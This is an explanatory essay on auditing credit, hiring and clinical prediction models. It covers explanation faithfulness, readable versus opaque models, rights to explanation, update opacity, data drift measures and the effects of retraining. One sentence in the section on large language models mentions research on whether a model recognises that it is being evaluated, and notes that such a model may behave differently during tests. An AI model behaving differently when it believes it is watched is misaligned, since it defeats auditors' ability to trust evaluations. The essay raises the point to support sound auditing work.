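An explanation is faithful if it describes the calculation that the model actually performs. The easiest test is to count how often a surrogate gives the same output as the model, but agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness. Rudin notes that a surrogate could predict a criminal risk model's output quite accurately from race, even if the model doesn't use race, because race is correlated with age and criminal history. She thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted its own statistical model to COMPAS scores and concluded that race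 influenced them. Her criticism doesn't apply to the error rates ProPublica reported for each group, which don't depend on that statistical model.

Another test replaces the trained model with an untrained one, whose outputs are meaningless, and checks whether the explanations change. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites a study in which some methods produced reassuring explanations even for an untrained model. An auditor can run this test without knowing the correct explanation, which is useful because usually nobody knows it. But passing the test shows only that an explanation depends on what the model has learned, and the explanation may still describe the model incorrectly.

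Auditors can also compare two explanation methods. If one ranks income and debt as the two most important inputs and the other ranks income and postcode, their agreement is 0.5 because they share one of the two. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) cite an earlier study that compared rankings from several methods and found that, most of the time, no two agreed. They also cite work on text classification in which two models that gave the same answer did not necessarily rely on similar words. Disagreement doesn't show which method is wrong, since the two may measure slightly different things, but if an auditor reports only one, the choice of method could change the finding.

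Newer methods have not removed these problems, so explanations can still mislead auditors. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) lists instability, inconsistency between methods, limited fidelity to the model and too little clinical validation, and concludes that many techniques may add to the uncertainty.

An auditor is safer treating an explanation as a lead and then testing the model directly. If an attribution gives postcode 9 points, the auditor can change only the postcode on several thousand applications and count how many decisions change. That count is evidence about the model even if the explanation is poor, although some of the altered applications may combine details that no real applicant has.

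An explanation that isn't faithful to the model may still help the people who use it. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency maps than with the black box alone, and were more likely to follow correct advice and overrule wrong advice. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a 2022 study in which saliency maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease on X-rays. These findings are compatible, because a second opinion can be useful even when it is worse than the first. Other studies that Hatherley and colleagues cite found that explanations made people more likely to accept wrong outputs, so a hospital would need to test its own staff with its own tool.

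### Should high-stakes models be readable?

Rudin argues that developers should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes work and build readable ones. Her article, which a journal published in 2019, rests on five premises:

1. When the data are tables of meaningful inputs, readable models usually predict about as well as opaque ones.
2. A post hoc explanation must be wrong for some cases, because if it matched the model completely, nobody would need the model.
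3. Even a correct explanation often omits too much to be useful.
4. People find it hard to combine an opaque score with facts that the model leaves out, and hard to spot mistakes in it.
5. When errors can ruin lives, a flawed model costs more than the extra work of building a readable one.

Rudin supports the claim about accuracy with several comparisons. Her rule list has error rates similar to COMPAS on the Florida data. In 2018 the credit scoring company FICO held a contest to build an opaque model and explain it. An additive model performed as well as the opaque entries and won a prize. In a project on New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Understanding the results helped the team correct its data, which improved performance much more. Rudin also argues from theory that many different models often fit a dataset almost equally well, so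 there is a good chance that at least one of them is readable.

This evidence is reasonably strong for credit and criminal justice, though much of it comes from projects that Rudin worked on. It is weaker for images, where the networks she describes, which compare parts of a picture with stored examples, are only "approximately as accurate" as the originals. Her claim that explanations must be wrong is also weaker than it seems, because an explanation can be true without fully describing the model. An exact Shapley attribution is a true statement about a model's outputs even though nobody could rebuild the model from it, just as an average is a true statement about a list of numbers.

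What an explanation leaves out is often the greater problem. Rudin shows two nearly identical saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them. Her example of a fact outside the model is the seriousness of the current charge, which COMPAS does not use. A judge could see this omission in a readable scorecard, but many judges may not know that COMPAS has it.

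Defenders of accurate opaque models reply that doctors already prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that they do. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2022) sets out this argument before rejecting it. On this view, choosing a less accurate model because people can read it harms patients, and *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* reports that critics have called the preference a "lethal prejudice". If an opaque triage model caught 83 of every 100 urgent patients and a readable one caught 80, using the readable model would mean missing three more people.

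The conflict here is smaller than the language suggests, because Rudin would require a readable model only where one performs equally well. Where the readable model performs worse, the comparison has to include the people who use it. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) argues that how well the person and the model perform together matters more than how well the model performs alone. Suppose nurses catch 5 of the 20 patients whom the readable model misses, because they can see what it ignored, but only 1 of the 17 whom the opaque model misses. The department then finds 85 patients with the readable model and 84 with the opaque one. A trial would be needed to show whether nurses really do this.

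The comparison with drugs is also weaker for a model that keeps retraining. A drug keeps the formula tested in its trial, but retraining may use data from different patients and change the model's parameters. The trial's evidence then covers a version that the hospital no longer uses. The hospital could run a new trial for every version, but Cinà and colleagues note that trials are slow and expensive.

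According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi and co-authors argued in 2021 that explanations of medical models can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour but not for judging a single case, because the user can't tell whether the explanation of that case is sensible and falls back on intuition. Cinà and colleagues accept this for images, since users can't tell from a map highlighting a kidney whether the network recognised it as a kidney. They think the problem matters less for patient records, where inputs such as glucose have a clear meaning. The objection is therefore less serious for auditors, who mostly study general behaviour, than for a patient or borrower who wants to know about one decision.

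Blackman and Veerapen's 2025 review of both sides of the medical debate found a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. That conclusion seems right for audits too. One of Rudin's weaker proposals is a reasonable rule: anyone who introduces an opaque model must also report how accurate an interpretable one would be. The auditor can then see any accuracy the organisation gains by using the opaque model, and can ask for the comparison again after retraining.

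### Legal rights to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions made solely by automated processing that significantly affect someone. Lawyers often describe its rules as creating a right to an explanation, but Rudin notes that they leave it unclear whether the explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, but it doesn't require anybody to use a readable model.

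*The regulation of artificial intelligence for health in Brazil* (2022) considers what a right to an explanation can require under Brazilian data protection law. It argues that explaining the entire process is neither feasible nor necessary, and that disclosing code or data may expose trade secrets or private information. An explanation should instead identify the main factors or those that determined the result, or deal with divergent results.

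Models often give different results after retraining. Two loan applicants with identical details may get different answers if they apply a week apart and the model is updated in between. If the update caused the difference, listing the main factors in the second decision won't explain it. The lender has to keep the version of the model that made each decision for as long as people can challenge that decision, because an explanation computed from a later version describes a different decision from the one the applicant received.

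### When an update changes the reasons

Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for when experts can't say why an updated model gives a different output from the previous version for the same case. He imagines a doctor who enters the same symptoms and history for two patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The newer version may be better on average and still wrong about a particular patient, so the doctor can't assume its diagnosis is the right one.

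Users also learn from experience when to trust a model. Hatherley cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which an update disrupted what people had learned, and the joint performance of people and model fell sharply before recovering. The period after an update may therefore be more dangerous than tests of the model alone suggest, and users may not know that an update has happened. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, note that thorough testing is often impractical in specialised work, so providers often update models silently or with little notice.

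One objection is that human experts change their minds too, and medical guidelines change without every doctor learning why. Hatherley replies that doctors can ask a colleague for the reasons behind a change of opinion, and that one model may affect millions of decisions at once. He also accepts that unexplained changes cause problems wherever they occur. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, frequent changes to the advice on protective equipment left doctors confused and distrustful.

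He considers several remedies and finds a weakness in each:

- A bi-factual explanation would answer the question directly, by saying why the new version gave one result and the old version gave another. Researchers have done little work on such methods, and they would probably share the inaccuracy of other post hoc explanations.
- An update card would tell users what has changed in a model's performance, training data and known limitations. Keeping cards current is impractical if a model changes every other day, and general information may not help with a particular patient.
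- Developers can favour updates with a high compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. If the old version was right about 890 patients and the new one is right about 860 of those, the score is 97%. Raising it tends to limit how much the update can improve the model.

An auditor who has working copies of a model from before and after an update can compare their explanations to learn something about what changed. Hatherley's claim that ordinary post hoc explanations provide no insight into what an update changed, since each describes one version, is too strong in this case. Suppose after retraining, the lender's model still gives the same applicant a score of 30 and a typical applicant 10, but her income alone now gives 20 and her debt alone gives 18. Her attributions are now 11 points for income and 9 for debt, compared with 7 and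 13 before. The decision is the same but the main reason has changed, which an auditor comparing only scores would miss. The comparison is less reliable when the software estimates the attributions, because part of the difference may be estimation error.

Until someone finds a better remedy, Hatherley would often prefer readable models. With a scorecard, an auditor can compare the old and new points and see that, say, being under 25 now counts for two points instead of one. But Rudin acknowledges that a small change in the data may lead an algorithm to a quite different model that is equally accurate. A bank that refitted its rule list every month might get a new set of rules each time, easy to read but unfamiliar to its staff. Requiring each update to keep the same inputs, unless someone justifies a change in writing, would make versions much easier to compare.

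### Do users notice when explanations change?

Wang and Yin tested what happens when an update changes a model's explanations but not its recommendations. Paid online workers each judged 30 cases with the help of a model that named the two inputs that mattered most. In one experiment, 361 valid participants judged whether mushrooms were poisonous. In two others, 394 and 412 judged whether borrowers would default. After 15 cases, the researchers announced that they had updated the model. Within each experiment, all participants then saw the same recommendations, but the explanations followed the old pattern for some and changed partly or almost completely for others.

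Changing the explanations had no reliable effect on how often people followed the advice in any experiment. In the mushroom task, it didn't reliably affect their stated trust in the model either. In the loan tasks, people had their own ideas about what matters. Their satisfaction rose by 0.38 standard deviations, compared with the group whose explanations stayed the same, when the explanations changed from details such as the month of the loan to income and credit score. It fell by 0.39 when the change went the other way. Stated trust moved in the same directions, but less clearly.

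Among those who had learned the model's original patterns, people who noticed more change in the explanations tended to believe the model had become more accurate, although its recommendations were the same for every group. An auditor therefore shouldn't take satisfied users as evidence that an update worked. A steady acceptance rate doesn't show that the reasons have stayed the same, either. The researchers think the effects were probably larger than they would be in practice, because the participants were not loan officers and the changes in explanation were deliberately made easy to see.

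### Advice that the next version doesn't honour

Rejected applicants may make changes in their lives based on an explanation. Hatherley quotes a standard example of a counterfactual, in which a bank tells an applicant that it refused her loan because her income was £30,000 and would have approved it at £45,000. Suppose the January version of the bank's model subtracts her debt from her income and approves anyone with at least £35,000 left. She owes £10,000, so the advice is correct. She takes a second job, reaches £45,000 and applies again in December.

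By then the bank has retrained the model, and the new version subtracts one and a half times the debt. That leaves her £30,000, so the bank refuses her again. She would now need an income of £50,000, or a debt of about £6,700 at her current income. The explanation in January was completely faithful to the model that produced it, and she followed it exactly.

Retraining is especially likely to invalidate such advice because developers usually look for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. An applicant who makes only that change barely qualifies, so a slight tightening of the rule would exclude them again. Advice with a margin, such as an income of £52,000, would stay valid through more updates, but the applicant would have to earn an extra £7,000 that they might not have needed.

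Before an update goes live, an auditor can measure how often it would reject people who followed the bank's advice. The auditor takes people whom the old version rejected, changes their details as the bank advised, and runs the new version on the result. If it would approve 320 of 500, the rejection rate is 36%. The bank could give the advice an expiry date and use the old version for anyone who follows it and reapplies by then. If the new version rejects these people because they are more likely to default, the bank would be accepting some losses to keep its promises. The people who run the bank have to decide whether to do so, and they should decide before they send the letters containing the advice.

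### Large language models

Some organisations now use large language models to summarise applications or rank candidates. These models are too large for anybody to follow their calculations. The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where Claude's developer Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, states that "nobody really knows how they work internally". A hiring manager can ask the model to explain a ranking, but the explanation is more output from the same model and may not describe how it reached that ranking.

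Researchers have tried to read the model's internal activity instead. In December 2025 Anthropic described "activation oracles", language models trained to answer questions in ordinary language about their own internal activity. An auditor could ask whether a model is representing a candidate's ethnicity while it processes a CV that never mentions it. The auditor would still need to check the answer, for example by changing the name on the CV and seeing whether the ranking changes.

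In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes how his team turned to more practical goals and came to judge its work by whether it helps with tasks that researchers can test. He was influenced partly by Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being evaluated. This matters to auditors because a model that can tell a test from a real case may behave differently during a test.

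Tools that read a hiring model's internal activity are most useful to an auditor for suggesting what to test. The auditor would have to recheck these tools after each model update, because a tool that reads one version correctly may be wrong about the next.

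## Drift when the world changes and the model does not

Drift is change over time in a model's input data or in how those inputs relate to outcomes. It affects even models that nobody updates. Drift can leave a model's predictions sound or make them useless, so an auditor needs to know exactly what has changed.

### Three kinds of drift

Let x stand for one person's inputs, such as income and debt, and y for the outcome, such as default. The probability of meeting a particular combination of the two is

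P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

For a credit model, P(x) describes who applies. The model estimates P(y|x), the probability of the outcome for people with inputs x.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the distribution of inputs (which statisticians call covariates), while P(y|x) stays the same. Suppose a lender starts advertising to students, and the share of applicants under 25 rises from 10% to 30%, but a young applicant with given details is as likely to default as before. The model's estimates for young people are still right if they were right before, but if they were poor because the training data contained few young people, the lender now relies on those poor estimates three times as often.

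Label shift is a change in how common the outcome is, while the people with each outcome look the same as before. In the emergency department where urgent cases fell from 100 to 50 in every 1,000 patients, the true and false positive rates stayed the same, but the risk at each score fell. The overall odds of needing urgent care fell from 100/900 to 50/950, or by a factor of 0.47, and by Bayes' rule the odds at every score fell by the same factor. If the model was calibrated before the shift, patients it scores at 30% now have a 17% risk.

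Concept drift is a change in P(y|x). *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained on patients treated before vaccines existed to predict COVID-19 deaths. After vaccination became common, it would dangerously overestimate the risk. But if the model had vaccination status as an input and had learned from some vaccinated patients, the same change would be mostly covariate shift. Whether a change causes concept drift or covariate shift therefore depends partly on the model's inputs.

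Writers also use the terms differently. That paper classifies the vaccine example as "data shift", and *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) describes a change in P(y|x) with P(x) held fixed, which is rare in practice. Label shift also changes P(y|x), as the fall from 30% to 17% shows. An audit report is clearer if it states which probabilities changed.

### Waiting for outcomes

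The most direct check for drift compares predictions with what happened, but this can take a long time. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank that accepts 100 customers with an average predicted default risk of 5%. If the model is accurate, about five will default. Default usually means missing three payments within 12 months, so the bank has to wait a year to count the defaults, and meanwhile it uses the same model to lend to other people. Banks therefore compare the model's inputs for current customers with those for customers in the development data.

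A lender that refuses an applicant does not learn whether they would have repaid. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) warns that covariate shift can look harmless among people with known outcomes even when the model performs much worse in groups whose outcomes nobody records. If a lender refuses 80% of applicants from one district, it can calculate its error rate for that district only from the 20% whom the model rated most likely to repay.

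Using a model can also change the outcomes it predicts. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) call this problem particularly hard in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of kidney injury, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk. Only 20 patients are injured, so the model appears to overestimate risk by a factor of two, although 40 would have been injured without the treatment. If the hospital then recalibrates the model to 20%, doctors may stop treating these patients. The auditor has to find out how staff used the scores before classifying a gap between predicted and observed risk as drift.

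### The population stability index

The population stability index is the most widely used measure of change in a credit model's inputs. To calculate it, the auditor divides an input into bands and records the share of people in each band at development (q) and recently (P). Each band contributes its change in share multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares:

PSI = Σ (P − q) × ln(P/q)

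| Income band | Share at development | Recent share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

By the usual rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and above 0.25 means a substantial one, so a lender would take no action at 0.063.

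The index cannot detect a changed link between income and default, because its formula does not include the outcome. Suppose the shares stay at 50%, 30% and 20%, but rising rents double the default rate in every band, from 8%, 4% and 2% to 16%, 8% and 4%. The index is zero because no share has changed, yet the overall default rate has doubled from 5.6% to 11.2%. Du Pisanie and colleagues similarly warn that debt-collection scorecards may look stable while inflation or higher interest rates make it harder for customers to pay.

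They also criticise the rule of thumb for ignoring the number of people and bands. With three bands and m recent applicants, chance alone pushes the index above roughly 6/m in one check out of 20. That threshold is 0.06 for 100 applicants, so the result in the table could almost be luck, but it is 0.0006 for 10,000 applicants, so the same result would almost certainly reflect a real change. Significance tests account for sample size, but in large samples they flag changes that hardly anyone would care about. When the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%, a standard test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%. The index also becomes infinite if a band was empty at development, as happens when a bank starts taking applications through a new channel.

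When the index rises, someone has to find out why. If a new credit provider looks up everyone's file for marketing purposes, every customer gains a credit enquiry, and a scorecard that penalises enquiries rates them as riskier than they are. Du Pisanie and colleagues set such changes in measurement aside as having no true effect on accuracy. But an audit of a high-risk model should include them, because they can lead a bank to refuse a borrower over another company's marketing.

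### Adaptive windowing

Adaptive windowing, or ADWIN, detects a change in the average of a stream of numbers. Usually the numbers are the model's errors, 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) sets out the procedure:

1. Add the newest number to a window of past numbers.
2. Split the window at every possible point and compare the average of the older part with that of the newer part.
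3. If the averages at any split differ by more than a threshold, report drift and discard the older part.
4. Otherwise keep the whole window and wait for the next number.

The window grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a change. In the original version of the method, the threshold for a split into n₀ older and n₁ newer numbers, n in total, is

ε = √[½ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ)]

where a smaller δ gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. Suppose a model makes errors in 10% of its first 1,000 decisions, and its error rate then jumps to 22%. With δ at 0.05, the threshold is still 13 points after 500 further decisions, so a gap of 12 points is not enough. It falls below 12 points after about 700, and ADWIN reports drift.

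A lender that waits 12 months for each outcome would get this alarm more than a year after the change. According to *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023), ADWIN accepts any stream of numbers, so the lender could run it on the model's scores, which are available immediately. But scores depend only on inputs, so monitoring them would miss the doubled default rate, just as the stability index does.

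### Calibration curves that update over time

A calibration curve shows how often the outcome occurs at each level of predicted risk. Auditors usually draw it once, from a fixed batch of cases, but software can also adjust it after every new outcome. A simple curve has the form

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

and perfect calibration means that a is 0 and b is 1. When a patient's outcome arrives (y, either 1 or 0), the software compares it with the curve's value for that patient (c). It then adds a small step times (y − c) to a, and the same amount times the log-odds of the predicted risk to b. It records the distance between the predicted risk and the curve, and passes the distances to ADWIN. If their average grows, ADWIN reports drift, and the cases left in its window are recent ones that may be suitable for recalibration.

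For example, suppose the model predicts a risk of 30% and the patient stays well. With a step of 0.01, a moves from 0 to −0.003. One patient barely changes the curve, but a long run of patients who do better than predicted might bring a to −0.5. The curve then gives 21% for a predicted risk of 30%, a distance of 9 points. Larger steps detect drift sooner but also react more to chance. The method still depends on outcomes, so a treatment that prevents the predicted illness will look like drift here too.

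### Why input alarms often mislead

Drift detectors that use only inputs often raise an alarm when a model's decisions are no worse. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested 15 existing detectors on 14 datasets, using models trained on millions of synthetic tables. None of the detectors used outcomes from the new data. On an adult income dataset, accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift, yet 12 of the 15 detectors raised an alarm on practically every batch of cases. On credit default data, accuracy fell by 2.8 points, and nine detectors raised an alarm that often.

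The researchers' own detector did better overall but still raised an alarm on at least 98% of batches from a bank marketing dataset, where accuracy fell by 4.4 points. They explain that monitoring inputs cannot fully solve the problem because a detector reacts to any shift, while accuracy changes only if the shift brings more or fewer of the cases that the model gets wrong. Suppose a credit model makes most of its mistakes about self-employed people. More applications from either nurses or self-employed plumbers would change the inputs, but only those from the plumbers would make the model less accurate.

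Nguyen and colleagues count any fall in accuracy of up to 4.8 points as benign. They take this limit from a statistical bound, not from a judgement about harm. A fall of 4.4 points means 44 more wrong decisions in every 1,000, and a hospital could reasonably want an alarm for that. Some of the alarms that Nguyen and colleagues count as false would therefore be useful for a high-risk model.

Input detectors can also find real problems. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, studied a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020. Their detector compared the model's outputs for earlier and later patients, without using patient outcomes. It found shifts when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests. In both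 cases, the AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks people by risk, fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. The detector found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test for heart damage, or for the pandemic period as a whole, though it did find one for April 2020, during the first lockdown. Averaging over a long period can hide a short shift, but checking every fortnight raises the chance of a false alarm.

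### The sepsis alerts of 2020

A well-known case of drift in hospitals is the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial system that warns staff about patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared its alerts three weeks before and three weeks after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases. Alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, while the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients with an alert therefore rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

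Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so their remaining patients were sicker on average. Even if none of the missing patients would have had an alert, the cancellations could have raised the share of patients with alerts to at most 14%, and they could not have increased the number of alerts. New or sicker patients must have caused many of the additional alerts. The study is good evidence that the workload changed, but Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so it does not show that the model's predictions got worse. The additional alerts may have been correct. As the researchers point out, even correct alerts can disrupt a hospital that is short of staff, and procedures designed for bacterial sepsis may not suit patients with COVID-19.

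### How unchanged models have aged

Studies give better evidence when they follow an unchanged model for several years and record outcomes. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on admissions from the next nine years. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study that tested EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland.

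Two newer studies use data that extend into the pandemic. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) used 27.8 million observations to examine a model that flags the 10% of US veterans at highest risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals, with about 371,000 cases in total.

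| Unchanged model | Years | Outcome rate | AUROC | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury, US veterans | 2003–2012 | 7.7% to 6.2% | About 0.75 throughout | Risk increasingly overestimated |
| EuroSCORE | 2001–2011 | 4.1% to 2.8% | 0.79–0.85, no steady decline | Average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% |
| Hospitalisation or death, US veterans | 2016–2020 | 3.8% to 3.0% | Stable | Precision fell from 18.3% to 14.3% |
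| Sepsis, one German hospital | 2018–2021 | 1.7% in both years | 0.96 in both years | Share of patients with alerts rose from 11.9% to 17.2% |

In all four cases the AUROC stayed about the same, so an audit that repeated only this measure would have found nothing wrong. AUROC measures only how well a model ranks people by risk. If everyone's risk falls by a third, the ranking stays the same, but every prediction is too high.

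EuroSCORE shows two kinds of drift at once. Patients became older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, which raised their predicted risk, while improvements in surgery and aftercare meant that fewer of them died. The model's overestimate of deaths grew from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 2.7. By the end, a hospital with an average death rate would have looked excellent compared with its EuroSCORE predictions.

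The type of model made some difference in the veterans' hospitals. Davis and colleagues found that overestimation grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the neural network and the random forest, which averages many decision trees. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis from the same research, found that when predicting deaths within 30 days, a regression that penalises large coefficients drifted about as little as the random forest, so an auditor can't assume that every regression will drift badly.

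For the newer veterans' model, the fall in precision comes almost entirely from the lower outcome rate. The model flagged 48% of the veterans who went on to have the outcome, both at the start and at the end. With 10% of all veterans flagged and an outcome rate of 3.0%, that gives a precision of about 14%, as Kolla and colleagues observed. They found no significant drift before 2019. Part of the later change may not reflect better health, because many people avoided hospitals during the pandemic and hospitalisation is part of the outcome. A flagged veteran who needed hospital care but avoided it may count as a false positive.

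The German results are more reassuring, but less so than the researchers suggest. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues found no pandemic surge in alerts and no significant loss of clinical benefit in any year. But at one hospital, the share of patients with sepsis alerts rose by 45% in three years, although sepsis was no more common. The researchers think the likely cause is longer patient records, which give the model more observations. Their test of benefit weighed correct alerts against false ones after making the outcome rate equal in all years, so it excludes any harm from a changing rate. Failing to find a significant difference is also weaker evidence than showing that the difference is small. Most of the researchers work for Dedalus, the company whose models they tested.

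### Leaving, recalibrating, retraining or withdrawing

Leaving the model unchanged is sometimes the right response to an alarm. In a simulation in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, the event rate stayed constant, and the updated models ended up worse calibrated than the one left unchanged. Each update fits some of the chance variation in recent data. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* used lung transplant data and included a strategy that applied a statistical test every quarter to select the type of update. The result was no update 12 times, recalibration seven times and a full refit five times. But frequent recalibration performed best overall in that study, so an update may still help when the test selects none.

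Recalibration adjusts the scores and keeps the rest of the model. It is the natural remedy when predictions are too high or too low but the ranking is still good, as with EuroSCORE. In the emergency department, one correction to the log-odds would turn the outdated 30% into 17%. Estimating one or two numbers requires data on far fewer outcomes than fitting a new model. Recalibration does not change decisions that depend only on rank. The veterans' model would still flag the same tenth of patients, with the same precision of 14%. The health service could raise precision by flagging fewer people, but it would then miss more of those who need help.

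Retraining makes sense when the ranking itself has become worse, or when a lasting change has altered what the inputs mean. Kolla and colleagues give the spread of telehealth as an example, because a patient who rarely visits a clinic may now be seeing a doctor by video. In Toronto, Subasri and colleagues found that retraining after a detected shift worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. They report that it raised the AUROC by 0.44 compared with the unchanged model during the pandemic. The comparison supports retraining after a shift, but a gain of that size is hard to believe, because the unchanged model would have to score 0.56 or less, close to guessing, even if the retrained one were perfect. For most groups of diagnoses in the same study, the model scored between 0.75 and 0.87.

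An organisation should withdraw a model, at least temporarily, when it may be causing serious harm and nobody can find out quickly enough whether it is. Michigan did this with its sepsis alerts, and Wong and colleagues argue that hospitals need to be able to assess and disable such systems quickly. An auditor can ask who has the authority to switch the model off and when they last practised doing so. Withdrawing the model also stops its correct warnings, so the hospital needs another way to find the patients it would have identified, and staff need to know how to use that method.

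## Retraining and how it changes a model's decisions

An organisation that retrains a model has to choose which past cases the new version will learn from. Two versions trained on different selections may be equally accurate overall but disagree about many individuals. The model's earlier decisions also affect the new training data, because they influence what happens to people and which outcomes are recorded.

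### What the new version learns from

Recalibration, the smallest kind of update, doesn't change how the model ranks people, so with a fixed threshold, any decisions that change all change in the same direction. For example, if recalibration lowers the scores, some patients are no longer flagged and no new ones are flagged.

Full retraining fits a new model to all the data collected so far, in which old cases may far outnumber new ones. Suppose a hospital records 10,000 similar patients a year, and a treatment introduced at the start of the fifth year cuts their risk of a complication from 30% to 15%. A model retrained on all five years would estimate the risk at about 27%, while one retrained on the fifth year alone would estimate it at 15%.

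Latest-batch retraining adapts faster, but it can cause forgetting, a loss of accuracy on kinds of cases that an earlier version handled well. If a hospital retrains every quarter on the latest quarter's patients, the version it starts using in October has been trained only on patients from July to September, when hardly anyone had influenza. An auditor can check for forgetting by keeping a fixed set of old cases, including rare ones, and testing every version on it.

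In online learning, the model changes slightly after every outcome. Suppose a simple credit model gives an applicant with two late payments a 20% risk of default, and she defaults. With a step size of 0.01, the model's weight for each late payment rises by 0.01 × (1 − 0.2) × 2, or 0.016. A lender that records 1,000 outcomes a day would have 1,000 versions of the model, so an auditor could test only occasional snapshots. Bertsimas, Digalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Machine Learning Model Retraining via Slowly Varying Sequences*, prefer periodic retraining on the full dataset for high-stakes work. They think online learning needs less computation but is less likely to generalise well, because each step uses only part of the data.

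Retraining can make a model more accurate. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* compared an unchanged model with retrained ones on emergency patients from 2018 to 2023. The unchanged model was correct for 83.0% of patients. A model retrained every six months was correct for 85.9%, and one retrained every three months did no better, at 85.7%.

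Each retraining also costs money and staff time. *When to retrain a machine learning model*, by Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, presents a method that forecasts a model's future performance and weighs the cost of retraining against the cost of poor performance. The method beat existing ones on seven datasets. For a high-risk model, the disruption to people who would receive different decisions should also count against retraining.

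### Equal accuracy, different decisions

A prediction flip is a case that gets a different decision after an update although its inputs are the same. With two possible decisions, one of them right, a flip happens exactly when one version is right and the other is wrong. If the versions have error rates e₁ and e₂, the share of flips F must satisfy

|e₁ − e₂| ≤ F ≤ e₁ + e₂

In the hospital admission study, the unchanged model made wrong predictions for 17.0% of patients, and the model retrained every six months did so for 14.1%. These accuracy figures show only that the two models' predictions differed for somewhere between 2.9% and 31.1% of patients.

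Retraining can flip a model's decisions even when the data give no reason to prefer one version. A hypothetical lender with 1,000 applicants could use a rule based on income or one based on time in the current job.

| Applicants | Number | Would repay | Income rule | Job rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, long in job | 400 | 380 | Approve | Approve |
| High income, new in job | 100 | 50 | Approve | Refuse |
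| Low income, long in job | 100 | 50 | Refuse | Approve |
| Low income, new in job | 400 | 100 | Refuse | Refuse |

Each rule is right about 780 of the 1,000 applicants. Each approves 500 people, of whom 430 would repay, so their true and false positive rates are also equal. But the rules disagree about 200 applicants. One or two extra defaults in the next batch of data could be enough for retraining to replace one rule with the other.

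Model multiplicity occurs when many models have nearly equal accuracy but disagree about individuals. For the 200 applicants in the middle rows, the decision depends on which of two equally good models the lender uses. The lender can tell a refused applicant that her income was too low, but not that refusing her made its decisions more accurate.

### An experiment with young diabetes patients

*An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) examines how these problems develop over several updates. It uses four public American datasets covering 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes and about 11,300 patient-weeks of glucose monitor readings. The model predicted whether a patient would have a high-risk week, meaning more than three episodes in which glucose stayed above 250 mg/dL for at least three hours.

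The researchers divided each dataset into six batches by date, with each patient in only one batch, and compared four strategies using logistic regression. They retrained on all past data, on the latest batch, on a random subset of past data about the size of one batch, or not at all. They tested each version on the next batch, as in real use, and also on a fixed tenth of the patients, so that they could compare successive versions on the same cases.

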